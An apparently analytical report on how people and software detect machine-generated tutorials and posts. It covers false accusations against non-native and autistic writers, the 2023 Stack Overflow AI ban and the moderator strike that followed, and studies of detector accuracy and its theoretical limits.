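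Agreement among reviewers is much weaker without such evidence, because they can read each other's reviews and may all be reacting to the same innocent feature. The example closest to a tutorial is an established technical publisher's guide to a CompTIA certification exam for IT workers. Four reviewers suspected AI, but the accusations against exam guides cited poor writing, phrases typical of AI or nothing in particular. Exam guides have a uniform structure because they follow a published list of objectives, just as some tutorials follow a template.

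Readers also seem more likely to blame AI for a book's faults when the book is about AI. Among reviews with strong complaints about shallow content, the share that also blamed AI was 13.0% for books about AI, 7.0% for other technical books and 4.4% for nontechnical ones. Some of this difference may be justified, since more of the books about AI may be machine-generated. But a shallow tutorial about chatbots will probably attract more suspicion than an equally shallow one about CSV files, even if people wrote both.

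Reviewers of technical books also treated bad grammar as a sign of AI, although the experienced readers described in the previous section associated mistakes with human writers. One reviewer of a security guide thought it was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". Only the first explanation implies machine authorship, and readers can't tell from the review which one is true.

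### People who pick up chatbot vocabulary

Someone who reads chatbot answers every day may start using the same words without copying any text. In 2024, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words such as "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release. Talks are useful evidence because a speaker can't paste in a chatbot's answer while talking, although they can read from a script that a model wrote.

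As people adopt a word common in machine-generated posts, it becomes weaker evidence that a post was machine-generated. Suppose the word appears in 20% of machine-generated posts and 1% of human-written ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. If 30% of all posts are machine-generated, a post with the word has a 90% chance of being one of them. If the word later appears in 4% of human-written posts, the ratio falls to 5 and the chance to 68%. A reader who still flags every post with the word would then be wrong about 32% of the flagged posts, up from 10%.

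The change also makes it less useful to compare a blogger's new posts with ones from before ChatGPT. A blogger who never wrote "crucial" in 2020 but often does in 2026 may be using a model, or may have picked the word up from reading.

Other writers react by avoiding the signs. Morgenstern and colleagues noticed while writing their paper that they had become wary of every em dash and every list of three. If many people do the same, these features will become rarer in human writing. Anyone who hasn't heard of them, or refuses to give them up, will then look more suspicious.

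### Non-native writers

Detectors can disadvantage people who write in a second language. Several early detectors relied directly or indirectly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. Models tend to write predictable text, so these detectors treated low perplexity as evidence of machine writing. People also write predictable text when they stick to common words and familiar constructions, as many do in a second language.

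Schnell describes the best-known test of this problem, by Weixin Liang and colleagues in 2023. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and at least one flagged 89. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, and the detectors flagged an average of 11.6% of the revised versions.

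Those figures apply to the detectors of early 2023, and later tests produced mixed results:

- Jiang and colleagues, whose work Schnell also discusses, built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers.
- The detection company Turnitin reported in 2023 that its own tool wrongly flagged non-native writers significantly more often only in texts of under 300 words.
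- Another 2023 study, by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, tested 14 detectors on human-written texts. Accuracy was 96% for texts in English but 76% for texts that software had translated into English.

The GRE result shows that a detector can treat both groups equally when its training essays resemble the ones it is used on, but leaves open whether a general-purpose detector would do so on a programming blog. Turnitin was testing its own product, and many forum answers are shorter than 300 words. It is debatable whether flagging the translated texts was a mistake, because a person supplied the ideas but software produced the English.

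The newer detectors in the Graphite study rarely flagged articles from before ChatGPT. But the study did not separate authors by native language, so the rate could still be high for a small group despite the low average.

Early detectors reacted to simple, predictable wording, but human readers may suspect non-native writers because of their mistakes. In experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, readers took grammatical mistakes and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine. A developer writing in a second language could be misjudged by both if a post has plain vocabulary and a wrong preposition. Asking a chatbot to correct the grammar might satisfy the reader, but it would make the post machine-edited.

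### Autistic writers

Some autistic people report that others mistake their writing for a chatbot's. One professor was accused of using AI to write emails and thought autism was the reason. The confusion is plausible because diagnostic guides describe autistic language with words such as "formal", "repetitive" and "pedantic", which readers also use for AI writing.

In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested whether a detector mistakes autistic people's writing for AI text. They collected 59,947 Reddit posts, with no more than one per user. Some came from 13 forums for autistic people, and the rest came from 12 general forums where people also tell personal stories and ask for advice. To keep the groups separate, the researchers removed general posts that mentioned autism or were written by anyone who also appeared in the autism group.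 They ran every post through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize text generated by GPT-2.

The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. It also flagged short posts more often than long ones, and the autism posts were shorter on average. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test using only posts of more than 300 words, cut to exactly 300. Among the 33,216 posts that remained, the gap between the two groups was slightly larger.

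| Posts | Autism forums | General forums | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.25 |
| Cut to 300 words | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.50 |

After adjusting for features such as sentence length and perplexity, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for posts from the autism forums (odds ratio 1.50). The detector flagged about 17 of every 1,000 posts from these forums and 12 of every 1,000 from the others. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the one Liang and colleagues found for non-native writers.

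The cause is unclear. The posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others, and their sentence lengths were no more uniform, so the explanation for the TOEFL essays doesn't seem to apply. The forums also discuss different subjects, which may have affected the detector's results. Chambers and Kelley inferred autism from where people posted, which puts some people in the wrong group and could make a real difference look smaller. Some of the newer posts may also be machine-generated.

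The study used a single detector, designed for a model from 2019, so its rates don't apply to current software. It did not test human readers. A person accused the professor, and no study here measures how often readers mistake human writing for machine-generated text.

Other groups may be at risk too. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The figures are self-reported and don't show whether the accusations came from software, teachers' impressions or both.

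### The Stack Overflow ban

Stack Overflow is the largest of the 173 question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network. Stack Exchange, Inc. owns the network, but volunteers, including moderators elected by users, run the sites from day to day.

In early December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it (announcement quoted in Willison, 2022). The answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and people without the expertise to check them were posting thousands. Finding the mistakes took careful reading by someone who knew the subject, and there were too few volunteers to keep up. Enforcing the ban was quicker than checking every answer, but moderators had to decide who had used ChatGPT.

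Moderators could go straight to a 30-day suspension. One told DevClass that they relied on patterns in users' behavior combined with other techniques. *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023) collects comments from some people who said they could recognize unedited ChatGPT output at a very high rate, and from others who started with one suspicious post and then looked through the user's history. A history can contain stronger evidence than any single answer, such as a sudden change of style or more long answers in an hour than a person could type.

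On May 29, 2023, Stack Exchange privately told its moderators to generally stop suspending people for AI-generated content. It later published the full policy (Stack Exchange, 2023). Moderators could now accept only a user's own "freely given" admission as evidence, and not detector scores, intuition or similarities in the structure of the user's answers. The company counted obvious leftovers from the chat window, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, as an admission. Moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting poor answers, as long as the suspension wasn't for using AI.

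### The company's evidence

The company's first argument was that detectors don't work on Stack Exchange posts. It had run two detectors on posts written before ChatGPT and found that they wrongly flagged 32%, give or take 6 percentage points. The error rate rose to around 50% when a flag from either detector was enough, and fell to about 12% when both had to flag the post.

The policy also described the 50% as the share of flags that could be wrong, but that share depends on the proportion of checked posts that are machine-generated, too.

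On June 7, Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, published more data in *GPT on the platform*. The company had retested one of the detectors on 500 answers written before ChatGPT, each at least 400 characters long. The detector scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the error rate depended on the threshold for flagging an answer.

| Score needed for a flag | Human answers wrongly flagged |
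|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 in 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.97 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.9975 | Roughly 1 in 50 |

The company wanted the detector to flag fewer than 1 in 50 human-written answers. Only the highest setting came close, and 500 answers are too few to measure such a low rate precisely. The company also didn't report how many ChatGPT answers the detector would still catch at that setting.

The second argument was that suspensions for using ChatGPT were uneven across countries. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many as their share of participation would predict, those in Bangladesh 2.7 times, those in India 1.75 times and those in the United States 0.6 times. The company had no data on native language, so it used country as a substitute and concluded that the detectors had probably introduced a bias.

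One commenter on the policy objected to this reasoning because ChatGPT may have been more popular in some countries. People who find it hard to write in English have an obvious reason to use it. To show bias, the company would have had to compare suspensions with ChatGPT use in each country, which it couldn't measure.

The third argument was that moderators had suspended too many users for the number of ChatGPT answers on the site. Beaudette looked at users who had posted at least three answers in a week. Before moderators could suspend people for using ChatGPT, about 0.4% of these users were suspended within three weeks. Afterward, 6.6% were. If each of those suspended users had posted exactly three ChatGPT answers, the site should have been receiving at least 330 such answers a week.

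Stack Overflow estimated the real number of machine-generated answers from saved drafts. The site saves a draft a few seconds after a user stops typing, so someone who pastes a finished answer leaves fewer drafts than someone who writes it on the site. Many people paste text they wrote themselves, so the method can't identify individual machine-generated answers, but a rise in the share of answers with few drafts gives a rough total. That total had fallen from around 700 a week in early 2023 to between 70 and 100.

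Taken literally, these figures mean that 70% to 80% of the suspended users were innocent. At three answers each, 330 answers correspond to 110 users, while 70 to 100 answers correspond to only 23 to 33. But the estimate assumes that ChatGPT users kept pasting finished answers. If they began editing the text on the site, perhaps to avoid suspicion, they would leave more drafts and drop out of the count. Part of the apparent fall in ChatGPT answers could then come from a change in how people posted them.

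In a statement to IT Brew (*Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023), Beaudette also blamed the detectors for many suspensions of users with "little or no prior content contributions". This makes the 6.6% harder to interpret, because a new user who posts several answers in a week could be an enthusiastic beginner or someone pasting from ChatGPT. The company did not publish a breakdown of suspensions by account age.

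Beaudette acknowledged that the company could not list any suspensions it knew to be mistaken. It had concluded that people can't reliably recognize ChatGPT answers, so its own staff couldn't check the moderators' decisions. The staff could not verify "many" of the suspensions that users appealed, but Beaudette gave no number.

### The moderators' reply and the strike

Moderators objected that the company had tested a method they didn't use. The moderator who spoke to DevClass agreed that detectors were unreliable and said that, for that reason, most of the moderators' methods didn't depend on them. The company's finding that detectors were biased didn't show that the suspensions were wrong. A poster involved in Stack Overflow's moderation, user162327, wrote that no automated detector had been a primary factor in removing answers there.

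In the May policy, Stack Exchange argued that users had learned what ChatGPT "sounds" like partly from detectors, so they would repeat the software's mistakes when judging by instinct. That could happen, but the company presented no test of it.

The moderators didn't publish an error rate for their judgments. They relied on their experience and confidence, which the studies in the previous section show to be a poor guide to accuracy. According to one reply to Beaudette's post, they had offered to take a blind test on answers of known origin, and the company had declined. The test would have been fairly easy to set up with old answers and new ChatGPT ones. It would have measured the error rate both sides were arguing about, but it would have left out the posting histories that moderators used in practice.

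The company made the conflict worse by publishing a milder version of its policy on May 30. As quoted in *What is the network policy regarding AI Generated content?*, the public text barred moderators from basing suspensions on "best guesses" from writing style and behavior. The private text went further, so moderators couldn't fully explain to users what they were objecting to.

The strike began in early June 2023. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from 2,070 messages and 14 interviews. Moderators organized it in a private chat, then publicly asked other users to join. They stopped handling reports, and spam piled up on the larger sites. The company told IT Brew that only 22% of moderators were taking part. A moderator called Mithical responded that the 127 involved made up most, if not all, of the network's most active moderation teams.

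False positives were only one of the issues in the strike. The people Wu, Ajmani and colleagues interviewed traced it to years of decisions the company had made without consulting them, including its removal of a well-known moderator in 2019. One former moderator doubted that the same AI policy would have caused a strike in 2015. The company also stopped publishing its regular archive of the sites' content, which angered contributors who had written that content for free. The strike is therefore good evidence of how little the two sides trusted each other, but not of how accurate the suspensions were.

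### The settlement and the current rule

In August 2023, Stack Exchange withdrew the May policy and replaced it with an interim one that the two sides had negotiated. Beaudette apologized to moderators who had read the earlier text as an accusation of racism.

Under the interim policy, moderators could again act without an admission. They needed either one sign listed as "strong" or several listed as "weak", and had to be able to explain their decision if the company asked. A third list contained signs the company wouldn't accept. One moderator said that, apart from the length of suspensions, things were much as they had been before May. The company also agreed to show a warning to users who paste text into the answer box.

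Neither side published the lists. The moderators had asked the company to keep them secret, because people who knew the signs could remove them from their answers. That concern is reasonable, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing the signs on old posts and innocent users from learning in advance what to avoid. In the settlement, the two sides agreed on which evidence moderators could use without establishing how often that evidence had been wrong.

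Stack Overflow has broadened its rule to ban all use of generative AI in posts, including asking a model to reword an answer that the user wrote. Under this rule, a moderator can correctly remove an answer as AI-generated even if a person solved the problem, wrote the explanation and used a chatbot only to correct the English. If a developer published the same text on a personal blog, no such rule would apply, and a reader who called it machine-generated would be wrong.

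## When machine-written posts go unnoticed, and what software still finds

When a machine-generated tutorial passes as human, the mistake mostly stays hidden because there is no wrongly accused author to object, which is how some false positives come to light. Many of the signs that readers look for can disappear when the author edits the chatbot's answer or asks for a different style, or when the model is newer than the reader's list of signs. Detectors and the best general-purpose models don't depend on those signs, and they still recognize most fully machine-generated text.

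### How edits and instructions remove the signs

Suppose a chatbot writes a 1,200-word tutorial, and the person publishing it first deletes a "Copy code" label, a generic opening sentence and a closing list of takeaways, about 60 words in total. The most visible signs are gone, but 95% of the model's text remains.

An author who cuts the telltale sentences from a machine-generated post may not be trying to hide anything. A good editor would cut the same sentences from a human draft because they waste the reader's time. The visible signs are therefore partly signs of carelessness, and readers will tend to miss machine-generated posts that were edited with some care.

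Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing advises editors not to treat the signs themselves as the problem, because removing them could make detection harder while leaving the serious faults in place. The same applies to tutorials, where deleting the word "crucial" doesn't fix code that calls an undefined function.

Instructions to a model can change a post's style before anyone edits it. Nearly all of Freeburg's test models dropped Markdown when asked for plain prose. A company may also routinely give its chatbot a house style to follow, and it can do so without thinking about detection.

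A model can also imitate a particular person. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit users and asked for two comments in the style of each. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. The model had reported being familiar with 166 of the users and had also recognized their real comments. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 74 of these 166 (45%), and for none of the 149 users who met neither condition.

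This test used a model as the judge, so it doesn't show that human readers would mistake the imitations for the real bloggers' writing. But it suggests a weakness in comparing a blogger's new posts with their old ones. If the blogger has a large public archive, a model may be able to reproduce some of the habits the reader is checking for. An Epoch AI analysis that Desai and colleagues cite found that detectors sometimes miss machine-generated text that imitates real authors.

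Some people rewrite machine-generated text to avoid detection, and how well this works depends on who or what is checking. Schnell cites experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues in which paraphrasing substantially reduced detectability. In the reader tests described earlier, prompts designed to make text seem more human made Wang and colleagues' experienced readers less accurate. However, the majority vote of the five experts still identified GPT-4o's articles after paraphrasing.

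### How the signs on Wikipedia have changed

Readers can also miss machine-generated text because they learned the signs from an older model's writing. Wikipedia's guide includes dates for many of its examples, so it provides a rough history of what editors have noticed.

| Date | Habit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Inflated significance | The origin of a town's name "highlights the enduring legacy of the community's resistance" |
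| February 2025 | Listing media coverage | A person "was featured in Vogue, Wired, Toronto Star, and other media" |
| August 2025 | Finding significance in a news mention | News coverage of a restaurant shows "its role as a well-known late-night venue" |
| November 2025 | Describing the sources themselves | Coverage appeared in "multiple high-quality, independent, and widely-read outlets" |

According to Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, emphasis on media coverage is more common in text from tools released in 2025 or later. Chatbots that can search the web may also continue the older habit of making vague claims about significance, but attach them to a named source, whether or not that source supports them.

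In October 2026 the guide named five signs as the most common in new machine-generated text, apart from unambiguous leftovers:

- Markdown
- edit summaries written by a model
- disclaimers about which sources are available and how to use them
- vague statements that two things are connected
- emphasis on attribution and media coverage

This list doesn't include any single favored word, such as "delve", or the em dash, which the version quoted by FlowingData a year earlier had discussed. Both are still well known among readers, so someone relying on popular advice may now be checking for habits that many new texts lack.

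The guide gives no counts, and a sign could drop off the list even if the models hadn't changed. Authors may have learned to delete it, or editors may have turned their attention to something else.

The current list is also of little use for tutorials. Markdown is normal on programming blogs, ordinary posts have no edit summaries, and few tutorials discuss their media coverage. Only the disclaimers and the vague connections remain, and no study in this report measures how often either appears in tutorials.

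### Why readers overestimate how many they catch

Everyday reading gives people a distorted picture of how well they recognize machine-generated text. Suppose a programmer reads 200 tutorials in a year, 60 of them machine-generated. The programmer suspects 20 and is right about 15. That is 25% of the machine-generated tutorials, and the other 45 went unnoticed.

Later, the programmer learns who wrote seven of the suspected tutorials. Six authors admit that a chatbot wrote the text, and the seventh publishes old drafts that prove otherwise. The programmer remembers six correct judgments and one mistake, which looks like 86% accuracy. The programmer doesn't count the 45 missed tutorials, still thinking that people wrote them.

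A reader who says that machine-generated tutorials are always easy to spot may have noticed only the obvious ones. This selection effect is sometimes called the toupee fallacy, after people who claim that every toupee looks fake because they have noticed only the bad ones.

Readers can get a rough upper limit on the share of machine-written posts they catch by counting how many posts they suspect. Pangram classified about 30% of the Medium posts in its browser sample as fully AI-generated. If that share holds for the posts a reader sees, someone who suspects only 5 posts in 100 catches at most 5 of the 30, or about 17%, and fewer if any of those suspicions are wrong.

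Lists of signs have the same limitation as personal experience. Wikipedia's editors can describe only the machine-generated text they have caught, so their guide may cover little of the text they miss. The guide warns readers not to rely too much on their own judgment and links to a quiz for testing it. A quiz avoids this selection effect because it also shows people the machine-generated text they didn't suspect.

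### What software finds in the same kinds of text

Desai and colleagues published the largest recent test in December 2026. It used 36,427 documents, averaging about 750 words each, from 24 collections. They gave ten general-purpose models one document at a time, without web access, and asked who had supplied the ideas and who had written the prose. They also ran Pangram 4.1, which judges only the prose. The table compares Pangram with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

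| Type of document | Number | Gemini 4 Carbon | Pangram 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully machine-generated | 16,149 | Caught 97.3% | Caught 96.7% |
| Fully human, in English | 9,687 | Wrongly flagged 1 | Wrongly flagged none |
| Human ideas, machine prose | 8,539 | Caught 81.3% | Not scored |
| Machine ideas, human prose | 50 | Flagged none | Flagged 2 |

Both programs had very low false positive rates. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 9,687 documents, though its true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. If these results held for tutorials, a flag from either program would raise the probability that a tutorial was machine-generated from 30% to over 99.9%.

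The researchers left 2,002 other human documents out of this count because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of the labels. Including them would not change the results much, since Pangram flagged about 0.1% of all the human documents and Carbon about 0.3%.

There are two other reasons for caution. Bradley Emi, one of the researchers, works at Pangram Labs, which also gave the project credits for using its detector. The test covered peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, academic writing and general web text, but no programming tutorials. The closest material was blog posts and wikiHow articles, so the results don't show how code blocks, commands or a fixed tutorial template would affect a verdict.

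General-purpose models have only recently become good at detecting machine-written prose. On a smaller sample, average accuracy on prose across the four types of document was 55% for GPT-4o (2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). Older advice against asking a chatbot whether a machine wrote a text was reasonable for the models of the time, but it is out of date for prose if you use one of the best current models.

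The wording of the question seems to matter little when a model judges prose. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right 88.3% of the time with a bare question and 89.8% with the researchers' detailed instructions. The instructions made a much larger difference when the model judged who had supplied the ideas, reducing false positives from 22.9% to 2.2%.

A model's explanation can still include a poor argument, such as that a date in the text shows it is older than language models. This argument appeared in 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human documents. When Opus used it for documents with human ideas and machine prose, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. A tutorial that mentions a 2021 software release could lead to this mistake, since anyone can write about old software in 2026.

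But the dates probably didn't cause most of those errors. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, Opus changed only four of its verdicts on the prose, the same number as when it judged the original documents a second time. It may have reached its verdicts for other reasons and then mentioned the date in support.

### Where the software does worse

Carbon missed nearly one in five documents with human ideas and machine prose, compared with about one in 37 fully machine-generated ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as Carbon, but ProseLens, a detector trained to judge prose, caught only 45.7%. This category matters for tutorials because an engineer who gives rough notes to a chatbot produces this mixture.

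But some of these misses count as errors only because Desai and colleagues classed even lightly edited human text as machine prose. If machine prose meant text whose wording came mostly from a model, calling these texts human would be correct. The 81.3% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for a tutorial that a model wrote in full from an engineer's notes.

Light editing may leave too little for software to find. Shan, Lee and Hao, whose texts form one of the 24 collections, concluded in a 2026 paper that AI leaves consistent stylistic traces when it writes a text but not when it edits one. If so, software that reliably recognizes a generated tutorial can still miss a chatbot's corrections to a tutorial written by a person.

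The detectors also disagreed more on newer documents. The researchers collected 1,000 US news articles and opinion pieces from November 10 and 11, 2026, after every model in the test had been released. Pangram labeled 188 of them AI-generated and the rest human. Of those 188, Carbon flagged 78.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95.2%.

These percentages measure agreement with Pangram, not accuracy, because nobody independently established who wrote the articles. Carbon may have missed 41 machine-generated articles, or Pangram may have wrongly flagged some of them. Pangram's low false positive rate elsewhere makes the first explanation more likely. Both programs may also have missed articles by a model too new for either to recognize, and comparing their results would not reveal those.

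Translation is another gap. The documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). If a developer writes a tutorial in Portuguese and publishes a machine translation in English, the ideas and original wording are the developer's, but software produced every English sentence. Readers could learn little about such a post from whether a detector flagged it.

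Some detectors also work poorly in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only 15.1% of the machine-generated texts in a multilingual test, so they used it only on English pages.

### Other tests of software

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* cites a 2025 evaluation by Jabarian and Imas that also reported high accuracy for Pangram on news, blogs, reviews and other texts. This evidence is not fully independent of the results from Desai and colleagues, who included 1,984 documents from that evaluation among their own.

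In a separate check on false positives by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, or about 0.01%. Open Pangram, however, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from the same period at the cutoff those researchers used.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues tested whether text from newer models is harder to detect in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026). They had 15 models write 1,000 texts each, then asked every model to judge all 15,000, along with 1,000 human texts. They told the writing models to avoid headings, lists and Markdown. Most of the texts were meant to be 150 to 300 words long, much shorter than a typical tutorial. The table shows average error rates by the age of the models.

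| Models acting as detectors | Missed text by 2023–24 models | Missed text by 2024–25 models | Missed text by 2026 models | Wrongly flagged human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The 2026 models missed about twice as much text by other 2026 models as text by older ones, so newer writing is harder to detect. Using a newer detector matters far more, however. For text by 2026 models, a verdict of "machine" from the average 2026 detector has a likelihood ratio of about 24 (86.6 ÷ 3.6), which would raise a 30% probability that a post is machine-written to 91%. The same verdict from a 2024–25 model has a ratio of only 1.4 and would raise that 30% to 38%.

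These error rates are higher than the ones Desai and colleagues report, probably because the texts were shorter, their plain format removed a useful clue, and the detectors were somewhat older models. The averages also combine strong and weak detectors; Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview alone was right 99.2% of the time. However, the human texts came from a collection published in 2024, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which could make their false positive rate look too low.

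The model that wrote a text has no special ability to recognize it. Four of the 15 models did significantly better on their own text than on text by other models of the same generation, and three did significantly worse. One of those three was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was about five percentage points less accurate on its own text. A reader who suspects that ChatGPT wrote a tutorial therefore has no particular reason to ask ChatGPT instead of another strong model.

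Specific details can hide machine authorship. DeepSeek-V3 labeled a GPT-3.5 text about medical malpractice as human, and its explanation listed detail and coherence among the reasons. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro labeled the same text as machine-generated, and its explanation listed predictable transitions and a uniform tone. Good tutorials are also detailed and coherent, whoever writes them, so a human reader could easily make the same mistake as DeepSeek-V3.

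### The limit on any detector

No detector can be perfect if people and models sometimes write the same text. Schnell explains this by imagining that every text comes from one of two lotteries. Each possible text x has probability P_H(x) in the human lottery and P_M(x) in the machine lottery. If half of all texts come from each lottery, the best strategy is to choose the one more likely to have produced the text.

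How well this strategy works depends on the total variation distance, D, between the two sets of probabilities:

D = ½ × the sum of |P_M(x) − P_H(x)| over all possible texts

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × D

The distance is 0 if the two lotteries are identical, and then nobody can do better than guessing. Perfect accuracy is possible only if the distance is 1, meaning no text could come from both.

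As a small invented example, suppose the only thing a detector can see is how many stock phrases a post contains.

| Stock phrases | Human posts | Machine-generated posts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| One | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Two or more | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 60 percentage points, so D is half of that, or 0.3. The best possible accuracy is 65%. A detector reaches this accuracy by labeling every post with at least one stock phrase as machine-generated, which is right for 60% of machine-generated posts and 70% of human ones.

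The best rule changes when the two kinds of post aren't equally common. If only 30% of posts are machine-generated, a post with one phrase is more likely to be human, so the detector should flag only posts with two or more. It would then be right 72% of the time, compared with 70% for calling every post human.

The 65% limit applies only to a detector that counts stock phrases. A detector that sees the full text has more information and may have a much higher limit, and Desai and colleagues' results suggest that it does. A detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate can never exceed D, the distance between the two kinds of text, so Pangram's results imply that D is at least about 0.97 for the human and fully machine-generated texts in their collections. For the non-expert readers who judged news and magazine articles, the difference between the two rates was only about 5 percentage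 points. Readers therefore fail on ordinary generated text mainly because they don't notice the differences that exist.

Some of that distance may come from differences in subject or format between the collections. It could be smaller for tutorials, because careful documentation by professional writers may resemble a model's output more than casual blog posts do.

### Longer texts and mixed authorship

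A longer text usually helps because it gives the detector more evidence. Suppose a certain habit appears in 40% of machine-written paragraphs and 20% of human ones, independently from one paragraph to the next. A detector that counts how many paragraphs have the habit could at best reach these accuracies, again with equal numbers of each kind of text:

| Paragraphs | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
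| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 50 | 94% |

No single paragraph in this example is strong evidence, but 50 together are. This is one reason software can be accurate on a whole article even when a reader can't point to any sentence that shows a machine wrote it.

The improvement depends on each paragraph providing separate evidence. If the habit comes from a template and so appears in every paragraph of a post or in none, 50 paragraphs are no better than one, and the limit stays at 60%. Schnell explains that adding text can't make the best possible detector worse but doesn't necessarily improve it. In a tutorial, ten sections that follow the same template may add little evidence beyond the first.

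A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. It also raises the limit on detection accuracy, by making the texts a model is likely to produce overlap less with those a person is likely to write. Yuan and colleagues note that several companies have announced watermarking systems, but most of the 15 models they tested did not have one switched on at the time.

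The two-lottery model doesn't cover mixed authorship. If an engineer writes three sections of a tutorial, a model writes two, and the engineer then revises all five, the result comes from neither lottery. A detector may still give a percentage, but *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* cautions that such percentages are software output and haven't been independently established as the share of AI-generated text.

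Schnell uses the paper's own history as an example. GPT-5.6 Pro suggested early structures and wrote portions of early drafts. Schnell chose the problem, rewrote most sections and sometimes asked another model for help with the language. The paper is AI-written if any contribution from a model counts, but probably not if a model must have produced most of the final wording. A better detector could not settle which definition to use.
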